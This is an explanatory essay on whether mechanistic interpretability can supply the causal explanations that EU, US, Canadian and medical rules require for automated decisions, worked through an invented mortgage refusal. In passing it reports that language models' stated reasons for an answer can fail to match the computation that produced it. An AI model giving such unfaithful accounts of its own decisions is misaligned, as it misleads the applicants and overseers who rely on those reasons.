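# Mechanistic interpretability as a source of causal explanations for regulated AI decisions

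## What is a mechanistic explanation of a model's decision?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its output by examining the numbers inside the network and changing them to see what happens. Training, rather than a programmer, sets most of those numbers, so a network's engineers usually cannot say how it arrives at a given answer, even though they can inspect every step of the arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for work to count as mechanistic: it must study the network's internals, not only its inputs and outputs, and it must support causal claims by intervening. A mechanistic explanation of a decision is therefore an account of which internal quantities produced it, backed by experiments on those quantities.

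Mechanistic explanations began as a research interest. They matter to lawyers and supervisors because neural networks now produce some of the decisions for which organizations owe people reasons. The running example from here on is an invented case in which a lender gives a language model the text of a mortgage application. The applicant has a credit score of 640, earns $58,000 a year and wants to borrow 92% of the property's value (the loan-to-value ratio). The model must answer "approve" or "deny", and it answers "deny". The lender now has to write to the applicant and needs to know what it can truthfully say caused the refusal.

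The question is how the model reached its decision. An experienced underwriter could pick one of the three obvious candidate reasons in a few seconds, but that would be a guess about what an underwriter would have done with the file.

### From text to a decision

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they process text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, and a figure like 58,000 may well take more than one. The model then replaces each token with a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The vector at a given layer and position in the text is called an *activation*.

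Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from other positions in the text, always from earlier ones to later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that at any position

final activation = starting vector + the sum, over all layers, of (attention output + MLP output).

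Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the mortgage case, the model's answer comes from the last position in the text, and the starting vector there encodes nothing about this applicant (the last token might be a colon). So if the 640 had any effect on the answer, attention carried that effect to the last position at some layer, and an analyst can look for it.

In its final step, the network converts the last activation into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes logits as unnormalized probabilities for what comes next. If we assume that "approve" and "deny" are single tokens, only their two logits matter here. The model's margin is the approve logit minus the deny logit, and a negative margin means deny. For this application the margin is -1.2. Because probabilities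 depend exponentially on logits, approval is about 0.30 times as likely as denial (e to the power -1.2). If the lender's software allows no other answer, the probabilities are roughly 23% for approval and 77% for denial. Anything that raised the margin by more than 1.2 would have reversed the decision, so explaining the decision means explaining why the margin was -1.2 rather than above zero.

The final activation is a sum, so the -1.2 can be split into one contribution per component. A normalization step complicates the arithmetic, but for a fixed input it acts approximately as a rescaling. The resulting list has two problems as an explanation. It captures only what each component adds directly to the output, and as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a component can also act indirectly, by changing what later layers compute.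 Also, an entry such as "the MLP in layer 14 contributed -0.4" doesn't give anyone a reason for the decision.

### Why single neurons make poor reasons

The obvious remedy is to look at smaller parts, such as neurons. A neuron is a single number inside an MLP. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, as early researchers hoped they all would, but most of those in large language models seem to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A mortgage application contains three of those four, so the neuron would be active throughout the form, and the lender could not tell from its activity what the model had picked up on.

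The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this by training a small network to store five properties in two dimensions and varying how often each property occurred. When all five were common, the network stored the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

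Directions that are not at right angles interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property that is fully present also registers at about 0.31 of its strength on each neighbour. This interference is tolerable as long as neighbouring properties rarely occur together. A space of thousands of dimensions has far more room than a plane, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These directions need not line up with single neurons, which is why individual neurons respond to odd mixtures of properties.

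Despite its popularity, it is uncertain how far this idea applies to real language models. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and four years later Barez and colleagues still classed superposition as a hypothesis. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each property its own. For the lender, why neurons are polysemantic matters less than the fact that they are, which many studies have observed. Studying larger components does not help much either. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, are also polysemantic, and that whole layers look too coarse.

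### Features, dictionaries and circuits

Researchers have therefore moved from neurons to directions. A *feature* is a direction in activation space (the space in which every activation is a point) that an analyst takes to stand for one property of the input or of the computation. The analyst measures how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activation onto that direction. Credit modellers use "feature" to mean a fact that goes into a model, such as the 640 on the application, which is here called an *input variable*. A direction along which the network's activations move whenever an application describes a weak borrower would be a feature, though the network may have no such direction. Some concepts seem to occupy curved surfaces rather than straight lines, so treating each concept as a single direction is a working approximation.

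A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is the most common tool for finding features. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where the d's are the directions and almost all of the strengths z are zero for any one input. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing the activation closely and penalizes it for using many entries at once. The dictionary is typically several times larger than the activation has dimensions, while some versions allow only a few dozen entries to be active at a time. Nothing in this procedure tells the SAE what a direction should mean. A person or another language model supplies the name afterwards, usually by reading the passages of text on which the feature is most active and guessing what they have in common.

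Features describe what is present at one point in the network. A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections that the analyst claims carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that continue repeated phrases. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the circuit matches the second "Aunt" to the first, retrieves the word that followed the first and raises the score for "Sally". A circuit's components may be heads and MLPs, or they may be features.

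Most of the early circuits, including this one, describe how a model performs a general task, which reflects the field's origins. Sharkey and colleagues trace the field to the question of how a model solves a whole class of problems. They assign the applicant's question, "why did my model make this particular decision?", to an older family of methods that score inputs. More recent work does look for the circuit behind a single output, which Barez and colleagues call query-level circuit discovery. A lender would have to rely on this newer, less settled work, often in the form of an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which.

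### What the model represents and what it uses

Suppose an analyst trains a small classifier, known as a *probe*, on the mortgage model's activations, and finds that it can recover the applicant's income bracket almost without error. This result doesn't justify telling the applicant that income counted against them, because it shows only that information about income is present in the network. Later layers may never use that information, in which case it is left over from earlier processing and did not contribute to the -1.2. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that "the model uses P" from a successful probe, or that "P is not encoded" from a failed one.

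Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which philosophy graduate students used the *logit lens*, a technique that applies a network's final scoring step to its intermediate layers to show what the model would output if it stopped there. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, typed a series of pairs (man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress) and ended with "pilot". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The logit lens cannot show whether the stereotype influenced the output or the network computed it and then discarded it. A compliance officer who saw something similar about an applicant's sex or ethnicity would be right to worry and order more tests, but could not yet say that it had influenced a lending decision.

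To find out what a model uses, an analyst has to change something and watch the output. There are three standard ways to do this.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If ablating a feature raises the mortgage model's margin from -1.2 to above zero, the refusal depended on that feature, at least under this method of ablation. If the margin doesn't change, the feature may still have contributed, because networks often carry the same information along several routes.

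*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, one asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in and the other asking the same about the Colosseum. The analyst runs both and stores the activations from the Eiffel Tower run. She then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation with its Eiffel Tower counterpart. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation was enough, in that context, to change the answer. A lender could do the same with two applications that differ only in credit score. However, Sharkey and colleagues note in a footnote that patching finds the components that matter for the *difference* between two prompts and misses whatever the prompts share. If both applications have a loan-to-value ratio of 92%, the experiment cannot show how that ratio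 affected the decision. The explanation therefore depends partly on which comparison case the analyst chooses.

*Steering* adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to shift the output in some way. A common method averages the activations over texts that show some behaviour, subtracts the average over texts that do not, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs. Researchers have used steering to make chat models more or less likely to refuse harmful requests. Steering gives good evidence that a direction in the activations can affect the output, but weaker evidence about what produced a past decision, which is what the applicant's letter is about. A vector strong enough to turn "deny" into "approve" may work through routes that played no part when the model processed the original application.

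With these tools, an analyst might give roughly this mechanistic explanation of the refusal: a feature that responds to thin borrower equity was active at the last position, attention had brought it there from the figure 92%, and removing the feature raises the margin above zero. An experiment could show any of these claims to be false.

A mechanistic explanation differs from two kinds of explanation that are much easier to get. An input-importance score, such as one from the popular method SHAP, estimates how much each input variable influenced the output but leaves out the steps in between. A model's stated reasons are more generated text, and Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which such text did not fully match the process behind the answer. If the mortgage model is asked why it refused and writes that the loan-to-value ratio was too high, that may be correct. But the model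 might write the same thing even if the ratio had contributed nothing to the -1.2, because lending documents contain many sentences like it.

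## What do laws and supervisors require to be explained, and to whom?

The explanation the lender must give depends mainly on where it lends. An applicant in the European Union can ask how the automated decision was made, while a refused applicant in the United States receives a short list of reasons, or at least notice of a right to one. Other rules concern people besides the applicant, such as the loan officers who work with the model and the authorities that inspect it. A separate rule for medical software concerns clinicians.

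### The refused applicant in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on a contract or consent must let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the refusal.

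That list of safeguards does not include an explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals are part of the preamble and not binding by themselves, so lawyers argued for years over whether applicants could demand an explanation of their own case or only a general description of the system. The binding text is Article 15(1)(h), which lets a person ask the *controller*, the organization that decides why and how to use their data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller normally has one month to answer. Articles 13 and 14 require it to give the same kind of information without being asked, around the time it obtains the data, but no decision has been made by then, so the information can only be general.

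The leading authority on Article 15(1)(h) is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive far more, including the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to see the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

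The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation as to the functioning of the mechanism involved" and of the result. It did not adopt the agency's position or the expert's list. The controller must concisely and intelligibly explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The complexity of the processing does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

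The Court used the word "mechanism", but two paragraphs later it ruled out the kind of explanation mechanistic interpretability produces, at least as the text of a letter. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. An attribution graph of the mortgage model, sent to the applicant as it stands, would fail for the same reason. The Court relied on guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, under which controllers should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria and need not disclose the full algorithm.

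For profiling like that in CK's case, the Court of Justice thought the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The mortgage lender might write, for instance, that the model would have approved a loan of 85% of the property's value. It could establish this by changing one figure and rerunning the model, without examining its activations. The Court left the matter to the national judges, however, so this is a plausible but not guaranteed way to comply.

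The words "actually applied" may matter more to a lender with a neural network. CK's good score was inconsistent with the refusal. If the Vienna court established that discrepancy, the agency would have to explain both it and the procedure that produced the real result. A clear explanation is therefore not enough if it describes a calculation that was not used. A lender that only passed on its model's stated reasons could also fall short, because those reasons may not describe how the model reached its decision.

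A controller that considers the information a trade secret must still hand it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice held that EU law precludes an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access where it would compromise a trade secret. A judge or regulator may therefore receive a much more technical explanation than the applicant.

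Article 22 can still apply when a lender buys its scores from someone else. The Court held in its earlier *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with someone, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. That is why CK's claim was against the agency rather than the phone operator. But if a loan officer reviews the mortgage file properly and reaches an independent view, the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing, and the applicant's claim to an explanation under the GDPR is much weaker. Companies that breach Articles 12 to 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

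### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, so the mortgage model very probably qualifies as high-risk.

Article 86, as adopted in 2024, lets a person such as a loan applicant ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of what the decision mainly consisted of and what part the AI system played in reaching it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, but the deployer must have taken it on the basis of the system's output. The right applies only where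 other EU law does not already provide it. For a fully automated refusal, the applicant would therefore mostly use the GDPR, and Article 86 becomes useful when a loan officer signs off on the model's "deny". In that case, the explanation also covers how much weight the officer gave to the model's answer, which experiments on the network's activations cannot reveal.

Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who work with a high-risk system. Under Article 13, the provider must make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that describe, where applicable, the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that human overseers can understand its capacities and limitations and interpret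 its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the "interpretation tools and methods available". This phrase is about as close as the Act comes to naming interpretability research, but a provider could meet the requirement with a much simpler tool, such as a chart of which input variables mattered most.

The most technical duty is in Annex IV, which sets out the documentation a provider must keep ready for the authorities. Point 2 calls for a description of the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and their rationale, what the system is meant to optimize, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The last item is straightforward for a scorecard with a dozen weights, but in a neural network, engineers use "parameters" for the billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can state the relevance of each. The drafters can hardly have meant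 that, but they left it unclear what a provider of a language model should write instead. Annex IV also concerns the system as a whole, so a provider could complete the file without examining why the model refused a particular applicant.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act and changed all these dates. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for the regulated products in Annex I, including medical devices. A provider of a credit model must therefore comply with Articles 13 and 14 and the documentation duty from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act as adopted exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly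 afterwards.

Article 86's start date is less clear. The article is in the Act's chapter on remedies, not the one on high-risk obligations, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act became applicable. But the right applies only to decisions involving a high-risk system, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A lender could therefore argue that no system is high-risk yet. Even if that argument failed, the system's provider would not yet have to give the lender the information needed to interpret the model's output. The realistic date to plan for seems to be 2 December 2027.

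The 2024 text of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for providers that breach Article 13 or 14. It does not list Article 86 among the provisions subject to this ceiling, which leaves member states to set the penalties for breaching it.

### The refused applicant in the United States

American law requires less detail, and the applicant usually gets it sooner. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a creditor that refuses credit to send an *adverse action notice* within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The creditor can state the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant of the right to request them. According to a 1976 Senate report quoted in a court opinion on law.co, the requirement was meant to show refused applicants where their credit standing fell short and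 give them a chance to correct the mistake if the creditor had acted on wrong or inadequate information.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, explains the rule in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The creditor must disclose its principal reasons. No set number is required, but giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It must name the true factor even when the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as in the commentary's example of "age of automobile".

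However, the creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" and leave the applicant to work out that the period was too short. In the mortgage case, it could write "loan-to-value ratio" without stating the 92% or what percentage the model would have accepted. So the American notice can be much less detailed than the European explanation, but it too must name factors that actually influenced the decision. If the ratio had no influence on the refusal, the notice is wrong, even if it looks reasonable to an underwriter.

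The CFPB commentary also describes acceptable ways for a creditor that uses a scoring system to select the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed. Suppose a conventional scorecard gave our applicant 48 points for credit score, 37 for income and 20 for loan-to-value ratio, and those who narrowly passed averaged 60, 40 and 50. The shortfalls are 12, 3 and 30, so the letter would list the loan-to-value ratio first and the credit score second. Another is to use the average for all applicants instead. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

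A language model doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender has no points to subtract, and it isn't obvious how to show that another method gives "substantially similar" results. Regulation B calls any system that is not a statistically sound scoring system a judgmental system. The reasons given for a judgmental decision must relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", and no person makes the decision in our example. The general rule about factors "actually considered or scored" presumably still applies, but the commentary's more specific instructions suit scorecards and loan officers better than neural networks.

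The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies to the applicant's credit score of 640. A lender that used the score in refusing credit must disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it (or five, if the number of recent inquiries is one of them). According to the CFPB commentary, this disclosure does not satisfy the ECOA. These factors explain the credit bureau's score, but the lender must also give the applicant its own reasons for the refusal.

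The CFPB's Circular 2022-03 stated that creditors could not use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that creditors must be able to validate the approximation. Circular 2023-03 added that ticking the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form was not enough. Both circulars were among the 67 guidance documents that the Bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, from the news outlet PYMNTS, lists Circular 2022-03, and *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025), from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, lists Circular 2023-03.

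The withdrawal did not change the regulation that the circulars interpreted, which is still in force. The point about sample forms is in Appendix C of Regulation B itself, which says that a creditor does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". That wording is still in the copy on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the Bureau did not question the content of any of the documents in its notice. A US government summary, the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. Lenders and applicants did lose the warning about explanation methods, which was the only passage in any of these American texts that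 directly addressed the accuracy of such methods.

### Bank supervisors

Banks also answer to supervisors, who care less about the individual applicant than about whether a bank understands the models it depends on. In the United States, the standard reference was SR 11-7, an April 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

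The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is the only document discussed here that mentions interpretability measures by name. They appear in its description of how a bank might validate a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions make sense. Examining the underlying theory is important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A bank could therefore use benchmarking instead of interpretability. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts with enough standing to force changes criticize the model. The same principles apply if a bank buys a model and the vendor withholds the code or data.

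The Federal Reserve guidance does not bind anyone directly. Supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to comply with it, though they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor model-risk management. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI and "agentic" AI (systems that take actions with some autonomy) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does not define generative AI, so a bank might argue that a language model that can only answer "approve" or "deny" is a classifier, but it is safer to assume that the footnote covers it. In that case, the guidance's mention of interpretability measures applies to ordinary statistical models, which are comparatively easy to interpret, but not to the language models for which researchers developed most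 mechanistic interpretability methods.

The OCC had promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, and it filled some of the gap with a framework dated 4 November 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the framework as a guide for the OCC's own examiners. The framework creates no new requirements, but it covers generative and agentic systems, including those used in credit decisions, and examiners may consider, among other factors, whether a system's outputs can be explained or traced. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. Such records could consist of prompts, outputs and approvals, and need not include activations. A few weeks earlier, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp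 up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that American regulators were already asking banks whether they could track and audit the decisions of AI agents.

Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has taken a broader approach. It published the final version of Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, so it appears to cover a language model that decides on mortgages. OSFI expects institutions to match their controls to each model's risk and to consider explainability, among other properties, when they do so. It does not prescribe a technique for explaining models.

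### Clinicians

American medical-device law gives developers a reason to explain their software's recommendations but does not order them to. Since December 2016, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, which frees its developers from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the software must enable a health professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exclusion, however well it explains its recommendations. Software that fails the condition is still lawful, but its developer has to deal with the FDA as a device manufacturer.

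The word "basis" could mean many things. In its 2022 guidance on the provision, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommended a plain-language summary of the logic or methods behind the recommendations, the data the developer relied on and the results of clinical validation. It also recommended showing the patient-specific information the clinician would need, including any missing or unexpected inputs. If a doctor sees that a program recommends a drug because of a kidney reading and a named clinical guideline, the doctor can check both. A list of the program's internal features would be of little use to the doctor unless somebody had first connected them to facts about the patient.

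### Whether any text asks for the internal mechanism

No provision in this group requires an explanation in terms of features, circuits or activations. Among the binding texts, Annex IV comes closest because it covers the logic of the algorithms, but the documentation it requires describes the system in general and goes to the authorities. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment uses the word "mechanism" but rejects the kind of detail a mechanistic analysis produces. The American model-risk guidance offers interpretability measures as an option and probably excludes the models in question.

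Several of the texts require the explanation to be true of the decision the organization made. The controller must describe the procedure "actually applied", and the creditor must name the factors "actually considered or scored". If mechanistic interpretability helps with compliance, it is more likely to serve as evidence that a short, plain statement is correct than as the statement itself. The table lists the duties by recipient and, for the AI Act, gives the dates that apply to a credit model.

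| Recipient | Who must explain, and under what text | What they must explain | From when | Does the text ask for internal mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person, EU | Controller, GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in intelligible form | May 2018, on request | No; a formula or a full list of steps is not enough |
| Affected person, EU | Deployer, AI Act Article 86 | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | Literally 2 August 2026, in practice probably 2 December 2027, on request | No |
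| Affected person, US | Creditor, ECOA and Regulation B | Principal reasons, naming factors actually considered or scored | Already applies; notice within 30 days of a completed application | No; the creditor may omit how or why a factor counted |
| Deployer, EU | Provider, AI Act Articles 13 and 14 | What deployers and overseers need to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 | No, though Article 14 mentions interpretation tools |
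| Supervisor, EU | Provider, AI Act Annex IV point 2 | General logic, design choices and relevance of the parameters | 2 December 2027 | In part, for the system as a whole |
| Supervisor, US | Bank, 2026 model-risk guidance (not binding) | Conceptual soundness, performance and limitations | April 2026 | Optional; generative AI is out of scope |
| Supervisor, US | Bank, OCC examiner framework (not binding) | Among other things, how far it can explain or trace outputs | November 2026 | No |
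| Supervisor, Canada | Financial institution, OSFI Guideline E-23 | Management of model risk, including explainability | 1 May 2027 | No |
| Clinician, US | Software developer, section 520(o)(1)(E), as a condition for avoiding device regulation | Basis of each recommendation, so that the clinician can review it independently | December 2016 | No |

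## What kind of causal claim would meet those requirements?

A lender that names the factors it "actually considered or scored", or describes the procedure it "actually applied", is making a causal claim. But "the loan-to-value ratio caused the refusal" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. The lender can check one meaning by rerunning the model on an edited form, another requires experiments inside the network, and a third isn't about the model.

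### Causes as things one could change

The account of causation that best fits this work is *interventionism*, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in different versions. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X, with other things held fixed, would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and brings the storm, so the needle predicts the storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Pearl marks the difference with a "do" operator. A storm is likely given that the needle is low, but the probability of a storm given do(needle low) is the same as the ordinary probability of a storm.

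The change has to be "surgical". In Woodward's version, the intervention alone must set the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, it must not be caused by anything that affects Y by such a route, and it must leave Y's other causes unchanged. A drug trial without a placebo group fails the requirement that no route bypass X, because the experience of being treated, rather than the drug, may make patients recover.

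A lender can meet these conditions unusually well for input variables. It can change the credit score on the form from 640 to 700, leave the rest of the text alone and run the same model again. If the file includes a letter apologizing for a poor credit record, someone has to decide whether to change that too. The conditions are harder to meet inside the network, because a patched activation or a steering vector may affect the output through a route that the original computation never used.

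According to *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), activation patching assumes that no such side routes exist, that the patched components account for all the causal pathways, and that the chosen measure of the output reflects the property of interest. Lin and Liu object that researchers report a measured effect as though it established which mechanism produced it. None of the 10 papers they audited had a section stating its assumptions, though they chose those papers deliberately and do not claim to know how common the omission is.

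### Four claims about one refusal

The lender might mean that *an input variable made the difference in this case*. If the ratio had been lower than 92% and everything else the same, the model would have approved the loan. This is an *input counterfactual*, and it comes closest to what applicants are owed, although an American notice can be vaguer.

Or the lender might mean that *an internal component carried the influence*, such as a feature that responds to low borrower equity. Mechanistic interpretability supplies claims of this kind. None of the legal texts require them, but they could back up the applicant's letter.

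A supervisor is more likely to want to know whether the model relies on the ratio in general, across thousands of applications. That can be true even if the ratio played no part in a particular refusal. Annex IV's documentation, a bank's review of conceptual soundness, and a provider's instructions to deployers all call for general claims of this kind, which an explanation of one refusal cannot establish, however thorough it is.

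Finally, someone might mean that *the variable causes the outcome in the world*, for instance that low equity makes borrowers more likely to default. A credit notice doesn't need this claim, as in the CFPB commentary's "age of automobile" example. Clinicians need something like it, because a doctor reviewing the basis for a drug recommendation wants to know whether kidney function affects the drug's safety, as well as whether the software used the kidney reading.

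*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) gives an example in which a feature could cause a model's prediction without causing the outcome it predicts. A bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and customers with savings above a million take out a safety deposit box. Every box owner therefore gets a loan, and a model trained on the bank's records might learn to predict approval from the box. Advising an applicant to rent one would be absurd, because the bank's rule considers only income and savings. But if the bank later let that model make the decisions, the box would be a true reason for some of its approvals.

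Advising applicants requires knowledge of the world, even when the counterfactual about the model's inputs is correct. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes someone who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan and finds a better-paid job. The new job resets the length of employment, which the lender also counts, so the next application may fail too. Beckers proposes that the explanation state which variables the applicant must leave alone. In his example, savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit, so an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 produce savings of 40,000 and a loan. An applicant who hears only that the income and deposit are sufficient might spend 20,000 of the savings and be refused.

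### An applicant who fails two tests

Suppose the lender replaces its language model with a simple rule that denies any applicant with a credit score below 660 or a loan-to-value ratio above 90%. Our applicant, with a score of 640 and a ratio of 92%, fails both tests.

| Credit score | Loan-to-value ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 92% | Deny |
| 660 | 92% | Deny |
| 640 | 90% | Deny |
| 660 | 90% | Approve |

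Lawyers commonly ask whether an outcome would have occurred *but for* the supposed cause. The low score and the high ratio were each enough for the lender to refuse, so removing only one would not have changed the decision. The but-for test therefore finds that neither caused the refusal. Changing the applicant's income makes no difference either, so the refusal seems to have no cause.

Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and it is a familiar difficulty for theories that define causes by what would have happened without them. Andreas and Guenther (2022) illustrate it with two neurons that fire together, each sufficient to excite a third. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl responded in *Causes and Explanations* with a definition of *actual causation*, meaning the causation of one particular event. They keep the but-for test but allow the analyst to apply it in a situation slightly different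 from the real one. If the analyst first sets the ratio to 85%, a score of 640 means denial and 660 means approval, so the score is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the ratio. Further conditions stop the definition from counting almost everything as a cause.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the definition. A set of facts X is now a cause of an outcome if

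1. the facts and the outcome both occurred;
2. the outcome would not have occurred if X had been different in some way, while some set of other variables (possibly empty) stayed at the values they *actually* had;
3. no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The ratio was actually 92%, so the analyst may no longer suppose that it was 85% while testing the score. Neither fact alone meets the second condition, but the pair does, because changing both produces an approval. On this version, the low score and the high ratio together are the cause of the refusal, and each is part of that cause, which Rosenberg and Glymour call a "partial cause" in *Joseph Y. Halpern, Actual Causality*.

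Halpern admits that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. The lender doesn't need to choose between the two versions, because both lead to the same notice, which should list the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio but not income. If the lender also wants to tell the applicant what would have worked, it should say that it would have approved the loan with a score of at least 660 *and* a ratio of no more than 90%. If it wrote "or" instead, the applicant might fix only one problem and be refused again.

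Software that writes such letters automatically has to try combinations of variables, because a search for a single decisive variable will sometimes find none. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons, which are concise but do not always exist, from sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be numerous. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) reports a similar result for formal models of argument, where Halpern's modified definition always yields an explanation and the but-for test sometimes yields none.

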